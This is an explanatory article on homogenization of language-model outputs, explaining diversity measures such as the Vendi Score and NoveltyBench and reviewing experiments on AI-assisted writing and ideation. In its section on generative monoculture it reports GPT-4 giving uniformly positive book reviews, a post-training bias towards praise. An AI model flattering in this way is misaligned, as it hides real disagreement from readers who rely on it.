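# Telling harmful homogenization from benign convergence on correct answers

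## What makes growing alike a loss?

People who use AI systems to write, answer questions or make decisions about other people often produce results that are more alike than they would otherwise be. The systems' own outputs also resemble one another. Researchers call this homogenization. Some of it is a benefit, since people agree more when they stop making mistakes. It is harmful when good alternatives or independent opinions disappear along with the mistakes. The measured increase in similarity can be the same in both cases.

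Suppose a language model attempts one arithmetic problem sixteen times. At first, some of its answers are right and others wrong; after more training, nearly all sixteen are right. Suppose the same model also writes sixteen short stories from a single prompt, and that after more training the stories, which used to differ, all share one plot. Any measure of how much the sixteen texts differ will fall in both cases. Hardly anyone would miss the wrong answers, but an editor looking for a story to print might well miss the other fifteen plots.

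In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested something close to both cases. They drew sixteen outputs per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish every stage of training. On a standard set of school arithmetic problems, the earliest version got about 8.5 of sixteen attempts right, and the finished versions about 15. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories in a batch of sixteen (a count to which near-duplicates add almost nothing) fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. These changes differ greatly in worth, but the loss of variety was almost equal when measured by distance in meaning. The arithmetic attempts kept 36% of their original variety after the first stage of further training, and the stories kept 37% by the end.

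The Olmo stories still had more than one plot, and a separate test for contradictions between texts found distinct narratives. But *Echoes in AI* (2025) found the same combinations of plot elements recurring within one model's stories and across different models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models in use this spring, using prompts that said little more than "write a story". Just over half the stories had a lighthouse in them, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". Popularity does not explain this, because "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in recent English novels, and only 3.8% of the stories in Olmo 3's later training data contained any of the eleven words. Attempts at a sum converge on one answer because it is correct, but there is no comparable reason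 to put a lighthouse in a story. Hamilton and Mimno suspect the repetition arises because training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, but they have not tested this.

### The basic terms

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs, judgments or decisions across a stated population, relative to a stated baseline. Researchers disagree about whether this fall is harmful in itself. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) treats it as a harm to minorities that also impoverishes everyone else. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) argues that it is not a problem in itself, because a model that becomes less toxic and more accurate will also have a smaller set of likely outputs. A definition that doesn't assume harm seems better, if only because it leaves that question to the evidence.

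Convergence is benign when it comes from dropping errors or poor options and loses no useful variety. Agreement on the correct answer to a sum is the obvious example.

Output diversity is how much a set of texts, ideas or solutions differ from one another. Judgment diversity is how much people or models differ in the answers they give to the same questions, as when ten doctors read one scan. One can fall without the other. For example, ten reports in ten different styles may all contain the same diagnosis.

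The baseline is the level of variety or agreement to which one compares the observed level. For the Olmo stories, it was the level of the same model at an earlier stage. Sixteen human writers would also have been a reasonable baseline, but the fall would probably have been a different size.

### Where the narrowing comes from

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It generates text by randomly drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can yield a different text each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are.

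Developers first train a base model to predict a very large body of existing text. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare outputs, and the training makes the favoured kind more likely. Many recent models are also rewarded for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. All of these steps move probability towards some outputs and away from others, so some narrowing is intended. The amount of narrowing depends partly on the examples. One line of Olmo 3 models lost 62% of its variety, averaged over fifteen tasks, during fine-tuning on answers from only two other models.

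Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, gave an early statement of the idea that such narrowing can be welcome in one task and unwelcome in another. They defined generative monoculture by an inequality:

$$\text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{gen}) < \text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{src})$$

Here $P_{src}$ is the distribution of human texts in the training data, $P_{gen}$ is the distribution of the model's outputs, and $h$ extracts one attribute of a text, such as the sentiment of a review or the algorithm in a program. Dispersion is any measure of spread. The inequality can hold whether the narrowing is good or bad.

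Wu and colleagues' two experiments do suggest a separation between harmful and benign convergence. In reviews of 742 books, GPT-4's average positivity under a plain prompt was above 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for every book, while human reviewers reached that level for only 2.8% of the books. A reader who relied on the model could not learn that a book had divided its readers. In programming, the models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the human ones, and they ran faster with less memory. Wu and colleagues think both results probably come from post-training, which favours what people like, including working code and praise. The base version of Meta's Llama 2 averaged above 0.95 for 5.9% of the books, compared with 82.1% for the version after preference training.

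These figures are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. The contrast between code and reviews has held up better than the figures.

### What variety is for

A fall in variety is harmful when it defeats a purpose that the variety served. There are at least five such purposes.

One loss from growing alike is that errors no longer cancel out. When people judge independently, their mistakes tend to point in different directions, so an average or a vote partly cancels them. A mistake that everyone makes stays in the result.

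Variety also helps discovery. People who search in different places cover more ground together, and an option that looks second-best today may matter later. Rios-Sialer adds that rare cases are often the most informative, as when outliers point scientists to hidden patterns or unusual inputs expose security holes. Peter and colleagues apply a similar idea to climate policy. They gave models from eight families 64 differently worded requests for the best climate solution, sorted the answers into 48 topics, and tracked which topics became more or less prominent during post-training. They worry that a solution that disappears from the answers may also disappear from public debate.

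Growing alike can also reduce choice. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a joke and always gets a knock-knock joke. The user wanted something else, even though no error has occurred and no discovery is at stake.

Some variety represents people who legitimately differ. When Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, write a love story about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in a relationship with a man. One such story is unobjectionable, but a thousand of them would leave out male nurses and nurses in same-sex relationships.

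The last purpose concerns decisions more than texts. A job applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps only if the second employer might decide differently. Under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, the second decision may repeat the first. Wu and colleagues, describing earlier research, note that repeated outcomes leave a rejected person little recourse. This can be true even if the algorithm's decisions are better on average than those of the employers it replaced.

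Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest case that people are losing something of value. Their opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argues that variety in language, perspective and reasoning makes groups good at solving problems, and that language models reduce this variety in a loop. Models learn the most frequent patterns from texts that over-represent wealthy, English-speaking populations, and post-training sharpens those patterns. Users then adopt the patterns and publish text containing them, which becomes training data for the next models.

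The evidence that models make people more alike is fairly strong for what people produce with a model's help. In experiments on creative ideas, participants using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more similar to other participants' ideas. There is also some evidence that models influence opinions. People who wrote with a model slanted for or against social media shifted their own views in later surveys. The evidence for lasting changes in how people think is much weaker. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies of reasoning and memory are lacking, and some of their evidence on perspectives comes from GPT-3.5. They also write that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the ablest individuals, but the title of the 2004 paper they cite, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, claims only that such groups "can"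 do so.

Sourati and colleagues concede that too much variety makes it hard for people to coordinate and understand one another, and that a common standard language can protect speakers of other dialects from prejudice. So even if variety is generally good, anyone who calls a drop in variety a loss has to name a purpose and show that the lost variety was serving it.

### Three kinds of question

The purposes at stake depend heavily on the question. Jain and colleagues sort requests to a language model into eight types by how far anyone can verify the answer and which differences a user would find meaningful. A coarser division into three is enough for judging convergence.

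Some questions have one correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest by area. If two people disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, so a fall in disagreement is good if the group has moved towards the truth. A move towards a shared mistake could produce the same fall. Variety may still be useful in how people reach the answer. The number 196 has nine divisors whichever method is used to find them, but a student might learn something from seeing two methods.

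Other prompts have many good answers, such as requests to name a Spanish-speaking country, tell a riddle or suggest a Mother's Day present. Convergence is benign here only until it starts removing good answers as well as bad ones.

People dispute whether moral and political questions have correct answers. Jain and colleagues group these questions, as requests for opinions, with requests for gift ideas, because nobody can verify the answer to either. They leave the philosophical argument about what counts as objective outside the scope of their paper. This grouping is sensible for many purposes, but hardly anyone believes in a single right gift, whereas many people believe there is a single right answer about capital punishment and many others deny it. Growing agreement might be moral progress if there is such an answer, but it looks more like the loss of a legitimate difference if there isn't.

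A model does damage when it misjudges whether a question has one correct answer. A model that treats storytelling like arithmetic will keep repeating the same story arc, and Jain and colleagues warn that a model that varies its answers about history just for variety could misrepresent what happened.

### One convergence, two verdicts

Variety serves several purposes, so the same convergence can be benign for one and harmful for another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) discusses the case of a person who asks a model how to manage severe chronic pain. For accuracy and safety, the answers should agree on drug interactions and dangerous doses. To be useful, they should also present a range of treatments. This conflict is fairly mild because the two demands apply to different parts of the answer, and a good reply can meet both.

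Code is similar up to a point. Wu and colleagues found a narrowing towards correct programs, which is welcome. But they also found that the correct programs used a smaller range of algorithms than correct human programs did, and the researchers feared that companies relying on such code would come to share security flaws. A buyer of one program would see only the benefit, not the shared risk. The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers did not look for shared flaws, so the risk remains a conjecture.

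In other cases, the same feature is both beneficial and harmful, and no argument can separate the two. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed over 880,000 texts and found that rewriting by language models kept the core content but cut the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. Polished text reveals less about its author, which protects writers from surveillance and discrimination but may also hide the simplified grammar and repetitions that can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

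Stories can improve individually while becoming less varied as a collection. An automated judge preferred the finished Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a reader who wants one story is probably better off, though the judge was itself a language model. The loss appears only when someone compares many stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that the strongest models converged on a generic narrative that comes close to individual human stories but lacks the variety of human authors taken together.

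Even agreement on arithmetic answers is not benign for every purpose. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of sixteen answers as the final one, accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose by 24% for the base model but only 0.4% for a finished model, whose attempts were already nearly identical. The finished model is still the better choice for a single attempt, since it is right 93% of the time against the base model's 56%. But agreement among its attempts is a poor check on whether it is right. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate because the attempts agreed on the misconception.

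## Which differences count, and how are they measured?

Two stories with the same plot and different character names are different texts, but an editor who has read one gains little from the other. A measure of variety can count such a pair as different or the same, and that choice can determine whether the measure shows a fall in variety. Earlier research found that a model's next token becomes more predictable during preference training. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this way and counted how many of its answers a user would find meaningfully different. The count did not collapse, and it sometimes rose. However, the model had already gone through one round of post-training, so the count may have fallen earlier.

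### Words and meanings

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a measure called Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number. Self-BLEU takes each text in turn and computes how far its n-grams recur in the others. For a pair of texts, Jain and colleagues use a simpler formula, which counts each word once:

$$d_{\text{vocab}} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of words in both texts}}{\text{number of words in either text}}$$

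Differences in wording are a poor guide to differences in content. Among the answers collected, "Cairo is the capital city of Egypt" and "Addis Ababa is the capital city of Ethiopia" share five of their ten distinct words, which gives a distance of 0.50. Two other answers both identify *Polymixia hollisterae* as the fish named after the scientist Gloria Hollister and differ only in phrasing. Their distance is 0.53, so the formula gives these two wordings of one answer a larger distance than the two different answers about capitals.

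Many recent studies compare meanings instead, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, that a trained model computes from a text. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If each list is treated as a direction in space, one minus the cosine of the angle between two of them serves as a distance: 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. The mean pairwise distance is the average over every pair among $n$ texts, where $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$:

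$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Mean pairwise distance is the most popular embedding measure, but it doesn't seem to be very good. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one feature at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics lay. A good measure should rank the sets correctly from least to most diverse. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on real sentences, and the researchers advise against using it.

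The results also depend on the embedding model. A model that captures writing style could not detect differences in meaning. Mean pairwise distance ranked sets of texts by number of topics reasonably well with one meaning-based model and badly with another.

The test used single sentences, so its results may not carry over to whole stories. It also examined only the order of the scores, so the size of a fall is weak evidence of how much meaning was lost. For example, the Olmo models' scores fell by nearly the same amount for sums and stories, but the two may have lost different amounts of meaning.

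### Sixteen answers in two groups

Friedman and Dieng, in *The Vendi Score* (2022), proposed measuring the effective number of different items in a sample, an approach borrowed from how ecologists estimate the effective number of species in a habitat.

The calculation starts with a similarity matrix $K$, a table with one row and one column for each of the $n$ texts. Each entry is the similarity of two texts, with 1 for identical texts. The next step is to divide every entry by $n$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the result. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent direction in which the texts differ. They sum to 1, so they behave like shares of a total. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy, a standard measure of how even a set of shares is:

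$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives sixteen answers that fall into two groups, with answers identical within a group and completely different between groups. The only nonzero eigenvalues are then the two groups' shares of the answers. With eight answers in each group, each share is 0.5, the entropy is $\log 2$ and the score is 2. With twelve in one group and four in the other, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.56 and the score is about 1.75.

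Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. If they split 8 and 8, 8 × 8 = 64 pairs cross between groups, so the mean pairwise distance is 64/120, or 0.53. If they split 12 and 4, 48 pairs cross, which gives 0.40. The table shows two more cases.

| Sixteen answers | Different answers | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 12 and 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Groups of 8 and 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.53 |
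| Eight groups of 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.93 |
| All different | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |

A plain count of different answers ignores how unevenly the answers are split among them. Mean pairwise distance barely changes when the number of kinds of answer rises from eight to sixteen. The Vendi Score reflects both the split and the number of kinds, but it also combines properties that a researcher might want to measure separately. For example, two groups of eight answers that are half alike score 1.75, the same as wholly unlike groups of twelve and four, because the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases. Su and colleagues found the same weakness in all 21 of their measures, none of which responded to only one of the three features they varied.

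Ecologists have long disagreed about how much rare types should count towards diversity, and *VendiRL* (2025) notes that some emphasise abundance and others balance. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores that weight rare and common items differently. For the 12 and 4 split, the version that gives rare answers full weight comes to 2, and the version that depends only on the largest group comes to 1.33. Someone who values variety for discovery would probably want the first version, since a rare idea may be the useful one.

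None of these numbers depends on what the groups contain. The Vendi Score is 1.75 whether the twelve answers are right and the four wrong, the four are right and the twelve wrong, or the groups are two good plots for a story.

### Contradictions, code and verdicts

Other measures count contradictions. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) used a model that labels a pair of texts as a contradiction, an entailment (one text follows from the other), or neutral. People tended to rate sets of chatbot replies as more diverse when the sets contained more contradictions, and less diverse when they contained more entailments. The number of neutral pairs had no relation to the ratings.

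A contradiction test works for replies that take opposite sides, but it misses the difference between suggesting flowers and suggesting a book as a present, because the two suggestions don't contradict each other. Two stories about the same lighthouse keeper contradict each other if his name is Elias in one and Thomas in the other. That may be why one such test found distinct narratives among the Olmo stories.

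Programs allow a stricter comparison. Software can turn a program into a tree that represents its structure, so that comparing two trees ignores layout and variable names. But two programs with different trees can do exactly the same thing, and a one-character change can break a program while leaving its tree almost intact. Shypula and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), ran the generated code, which let them measure quality and diversity together. Comparing only the outputs misses differences in method, because a fast and a slow sorting method return the same list. Checking for shared security flaws would require looking at the structure as well.

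For judgments, the usual first measure is raw agreement, the proportion of pairs of judges who give the same answer. If the sixteen answers came from sixteen doctors choosing between two diagnoses, raw agreement would be 0.47 for the even split and 0.60 for the 12 and 4 split. In each case, this is one minus the mean pairwise distance. Raw agreement ignores the doctors' reasons, and on a five-point scale it treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. It also doesn't correct for agreement by chance, and two doctors who tossed coins would agree half the time.

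### Distinct and useful answers

Functional diversity counts only the differences that matter to a user for the task at hand. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names does not count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of model outputs by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to apply it.

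The scoring procedure draws $k$ answers to a prompt from the model and sorts them one at a time. The trained classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none match. The final number of groups is called distinct$_k$.

The test has 1,100 prompts with many good answers, and twenty models, now well out of date, answered each prompt ten times. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers per prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Five of GPT-4o's names for a dappled-grey filly were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight of the researchers suggested eight different names, including Jumpy, Oolong and Greg. Three of the models roughly matched the variety of the human group when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, so they could produce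 other answers but rarely did so without being told to.

The most varied model was the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, with 6.74 distinct answers. Many of them were poor, which is why Zhang and colleagues also define a score that includes quality:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\text{new}_i\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model, a program trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The term $\text{new}_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an old one. The weight $w_i$ is the chance that a user reaches answer $i$ if they ask for another answer with probability $p = 0.8$ each time, so later answers count for less. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes ten perfect, distinct answers score 10.

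On this measure, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Another small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, scored highest at 4.63, with 5.66 distinct answers. The variety in small models was therefore partly useful and partly noise.

The formula suits only prompts for which people want variety. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, which seems fair if the prompt asks for a riddle but absurd if it asks for the answer to a sum. Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts with a single answer, but they leave open how much variety users want for the rest. For example, GPT-4o repeatedly recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of 2023, while the eight researchers named eight different cars, and a buyer might reasonably prefer the consistent recommendation.

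Automated judges are only moderately good at recognising a meaningful difference. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the 100 pairs held back from training according to the paper's main text, but on 71% according to its appendix. Standard similarity scores based on shared word sequences or embeddings did worse, as did OpenAI models that the researchers had trained for the task.

### What should vary in each task

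Jain and colleagues think that using a single rule for all prompts is part of the problem, because people look for different kinds of variation in a proof than in a poem. For each of the eight categories in their taxonomy, they specify which differences count and, for some, what should stay fixed. The other entries in the last column follow from what the prompts ask for.

| Category | Example | What should vary | What should stay fixed |
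|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Which fish bears Gloria Hollister's name? | Nothing, except perhaps wording | The answer |
| Several correct answers | List a capital city in Africa | Which correct answer appears | Correctness |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | The option chosen | The range of options |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | The result |
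| Problem with several solutions | Tighten a door knob without a screwdriver | The solution or the method | That it works with the tools available |
| Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | Support from credible sources |
| Creative writing | Write a four-line love poem | Tone, genre, theme, structure and so on | The form and subject requested |
| Advice or opinions | Suggest one birthday present | The viewpoint | Any limits the user sets |

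A math problem shows why the last two columns have to be separate. Suppose $2^8 = 4^x$. One way to find $x$ is to write 4 as $2^2$, which gives $2^8 = 2^{2x}$, so $8 = 2x$ and $x = 4$. Another is to take logarithms of both sides, which gives $8\ln 2 = 2x\ln 2$, and again $x = 4$. Under the taxonomy these are two different responses, although a comparison of final answers would count them as the same.

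Dhingra is stricter and treats divergent reasoning as a sign of unreliability, because some of the paths lead to wrong results. That worry is reasonable when nobody checks the results. Jain and colleagues assume the result is right when they count methods, which can mislead badly. At its most random setting, the small model Mistral 7B produced 4.44 different methods in five attempts, against 1.27 for GPT-4o under ordinary sampling. But on the fifty competition problems that make up most of the category, Mistral's accuracy was 6%, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o, so most of Mistral's methods led to wrong answers.

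To test the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues had 22 professional annotators label 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers as the same or different. Half of the annotators decided for themselves which differences were meaningful, and the other half used the taxonomy's definitions. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the taxonomy seems to capture distinctions that people already make. When language models judged the pairs using the same definitions, their verdicts correlated with those of the unguided group at 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation with the unguided verdicts was 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier.

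The judges' advantage is real but less impressive than it looks, because they knew the correct category of every prompt and some of their perfect scores come from only fifteen pairs. For creative writing, where people worry most about sameness, two of the three judges did worse than embedding distance. The annotators also had trouble with creative writing. They agreed with one another 74% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. The study also dropped the mathematics pairs because several annotators could not follow the solutions, so it provides no human check on the distinction between method and result.

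Jain and colleagues then used the taxonomy to produce varied answers. The model first sorts a prompt into a category and then receives a matching instruction. For a problem with one solution, the instruction is to use a different strategy, with a note that only one answer is correct. For a story, it is to change elements such as tone, genre and point of view. The model can write all five answers in a single response, or one at a time with access to the earlier ones.

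The second method worked well with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. Ordinary sampling gave 1.47 distinct pieces of creative writing out of five, a general request for a different response gave 2.98, and the specific instruction gave 4.62. The number of distinct mathematical methods rose from 1.04 to 1.38 and then 2.49. For questions with one correct answer, the general request raised the number of different answers from 1.28 to 1.60, while the specific instruction lowered it to 1.08. Smaller models benefited less reliably, partly because they often chose the wrong category. Mistral 7B sorted only 46% of prompts correctly.

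Consistent answers can still be wrong. When GPT-4o wrote its five answers in one go under the specific instruction, all five agreed on every question in the first category, which is the ideal by this measure. Its accuracy on fifty deliberately hard factual questions was 28%, compared with 36% under ordinary sampling. That difference is within the margin of error, but the model was usually wrong in both cases, and the instruction made its answers more consistent without measurably improving accuracy.

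### Does variety cost quality?

Researchers often report that more varied outputs are lower in quality. Jain and colleagues argue that this trade-off may come from measuring both diversity and quality without regard to the task. Scores from the reward model they tested support the argument about quality. For a request to name an African capital, it gave "Addis Ababa" 0.12 and "Cairo" −0.20, although both are correct. For a request to pick a number between 1 and 100, it gave 42 a score of 0.35 and 6 a score of −0.25. A model scored this way can lose marks just by switching from one good answer to another.

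Their alternative is a checklist of three to five yes-or-no questions that a language model writes for each prompt, such as whether a love poem has exactly four lines. The model then grades the answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). When they plotted these grades against functional diversity, averaged over every category except questions with one correct answer, the trade-off for GPT-4o looked negligible.

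Some losses were much larger than the average. When GPT-4o went from ordinary sampling to the specific instruction for five answers at once, its grade fell from 4.66 to 3.66 on practical problems and from 4.41 to 3.39 on encyclopedic questions. A loss of about one point on a five-point scale is hard to call negligible. Some of it may be due to length, because all five answers had to fit into 1,024 tokens. But when GPT-4o wrote its answers one after another, each with its own token limit, the grades still fell by about 0.4 in both categories.

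So part of the trade-off is an artefact of measurement, and the rest is real and depends on how many good answers exist. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote its answers one after another, its grade for creative writing fell by only 0.20 while the number of distinct pieces tripled. Its grade on practical problems fell by 0.54. The paper's example of two functionally different answers to the door-knob problem suggests why. One is to grip the screws with rusty pliers. The other is to wrap a rubber band around the base of the knob, with a caveat that this won't tighten the screws.

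## In which population is variety falling?

Suppose ten people ask the same chatbot how to reduce traffic in their town, and all ten get the same five suggestions. If the suggestions are very different from one another, each person may have a wider range of ideas than they would have had alone. But the ten of them now have only five ideas in total, so variety across the group has probably fallen.

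Researchers have looked for falling variety in five kinds of population.

| Population | What they compare | A question they might ask |
|---|---|---|
| One model (within-model similarity) | Its repeated answers to one prompt | Do sixteen of its stories share a plot? |
| Several models (between-model similarity) | Answers from different models | Do models from rival companies share a plot? |
| One person | That person's successive ideas | Does a writer keep returning to one plot? |
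| People who share a tool | Work by different users | Do different users submit the same plot? |
| A society or a literature | Everything people publish, with or without AI | Do this year's novels share more plots than those of 2015? |

A fall in variety in one of these populations is weak evidence of a fall in another. A model that repeats itself will make its users alike only if they give it similar prompts and keep what it produces. Someone who asks for a ghost story set in a launderette is less likely to get the model's usual setting. A chatbot may also never repeat itself within a conversation but give every user the same answers. People who share a tool can become more alike without their society doing so, because most people don't use the tool or because users of other tools are changing in different ways. The variety of a literature also depends on how many people write and what editors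 choose. If a tool makes the average pair of stories more alike but doubles the number of people writing them, readers may still have more plots to choose from.

### Variance within people and between them

For ideas on a numerical scale, there is an exact relation between one person's variety and the group's. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose $N$ people each have the same number of ideas. Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the mean of person $i$'s ideas, $s_i^2$ their variance around that mean, and $\bar{x}$ the mean of everyone's ideas. Then

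$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The first term is the average variance within persons, and the second is the variance between their means.

Two people might each think of three suggestions about traffic, rated from 1 for the cheapest to 10 for the most expensive. One person's suggestions are rated 1, 2 and 3, and the other's are rated 8, 9 and 10. After consulting a chatbot, each person ends up with suggestions rated 3, 5.5 and 8.

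| | Average variance within persons | Variance between their means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (1, 2, 3 and 8, 9, 10) | 0.67 | 12.25 | 12.92 |
| After (both at 3, 5.5, 8) | 4.17 | 0 | 4.17 |

Each person's range has widened from two points to five, so both could truthfully say that the chatbot had broadened their thinking. But the total range has fallen by about two thirds, and the cheapest and most expensive suggestions have disappeared.

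In the reverse of this example, each person's range shrinks while the group's variance triples. That might happen if everyone had a personalised assistant that reinforced their own habits. In *Language models and language change*, Trott describes a similar pair of possibilities for language. Under the homogenization hypothesis, widespread use of language models reduces variation and prevents further change. Under the "nova" hypothesis, it produces many micro-languages, each tuned to one user or one model. Which hypothesis is closer to the truth depends partly on whether most people use the same model without customising it.

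The decomposition also works for embeddings, with the variances summed over all coordinates. For embeddings of length 1, the mean pairwise distance among $n$ texts is the total variance multiplied by $n/(n-1)$. So a study that reports only the mean pairwise distance among all of a group's ideas has measured the sum of the two parts, and readers can't tell which part changed.

### Early experiments with one tool

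Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, measured variety between people separately from variety within each person's ideas. They gave people eight minutes per task to list as many unusual ideas as possible, such as ways to make a stuffed toy more fun, or the consequences of a fog that hid everything but people's feet. Each person did two tasks with ChatGPT 3.5 and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with advice such as "Turn it upside down". The participants produced 1,271 ideas. Ideas from different people were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, but each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either.

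Anderson and colleagues infer that ChatGPT gives different users similar ideas but doesn't limit each user to a single line of thought. This is plausible, but the analysis included only 33 people and could have missed a modest change in how varied each person's ideas were. ChatGPT users also produced more ideas, in more categories, so the group may have had as many different ideas as before even though the average pair of ideas was more alike.

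Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. They randomly divided the writers into three groups: 95 wrote alone, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. About 88% of those who could request an idea did so, but they could not copy and paste it.

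Another 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing that some writers had access to AI, and rated them on nine-point scales. The novelty score was the average of ratings for how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score was the average of ratings for how appropriate the story was for its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to take it on. To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group.

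| Change relative to writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The rise was only 0.87 points on a hundred-point scale, but that is about 11% of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. The stories also moved about 4 points towards the AI ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they had read.

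Each reader saw only six stories, so the stories could seem more novel even as they grew more alike. The improvement went mostly to participants who scored low on a quick creativity test, taken before writing, that asked them to name ten words as different from one another as possible. Access to five ideas raised the novelty of low scorers' stories by 10.7% and their usefulness by 11.5%, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

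Doshi and Hauser describe a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using the tool, but the public ends up with a narrower range of stories. Their experiment supports the first claim and gives some support to the second. Every idea on a given topic came from the same model and the same fixed prompt, whereas writers outside the laboratory would ask for different things. Each person also wrote only one story, so the experiment provides no evidence about a writer's successive stories.

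Both of these experiments leave open whether the people changed or only their texts did. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, could tell the two apart because they recorded every keystroke. They hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays. For another third, they could request continuations from GPT-3, a base model, and for the last third, from InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

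Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from both models, and each model contributed roughly a third of the text, but only the InstructGPT essays became significantly more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the key points of two essays on the same topic was 0.154 for essays written without a model, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The extra similarity came mainly from the sentences that InstructGPT supplied, and the text that people typed themselves was unaffected. The essays are therefore evidence that the texts became more uniform, but not that the writers did. Since the writers used both models about equally, the contrast with GPT-3 also suggests that post-training caused the increase.

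### The pooled evidence

These experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which nobody would choose today. The current summary is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which pools 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people who worked with generative AI to people who worked without it. Several effect sizes can come from the same study and even the same participants, so treating all 61 as independent would exaggerate the amount of evidence. The paper therefore uses a three-level model, which separates variation among results within a study from variation between studies.

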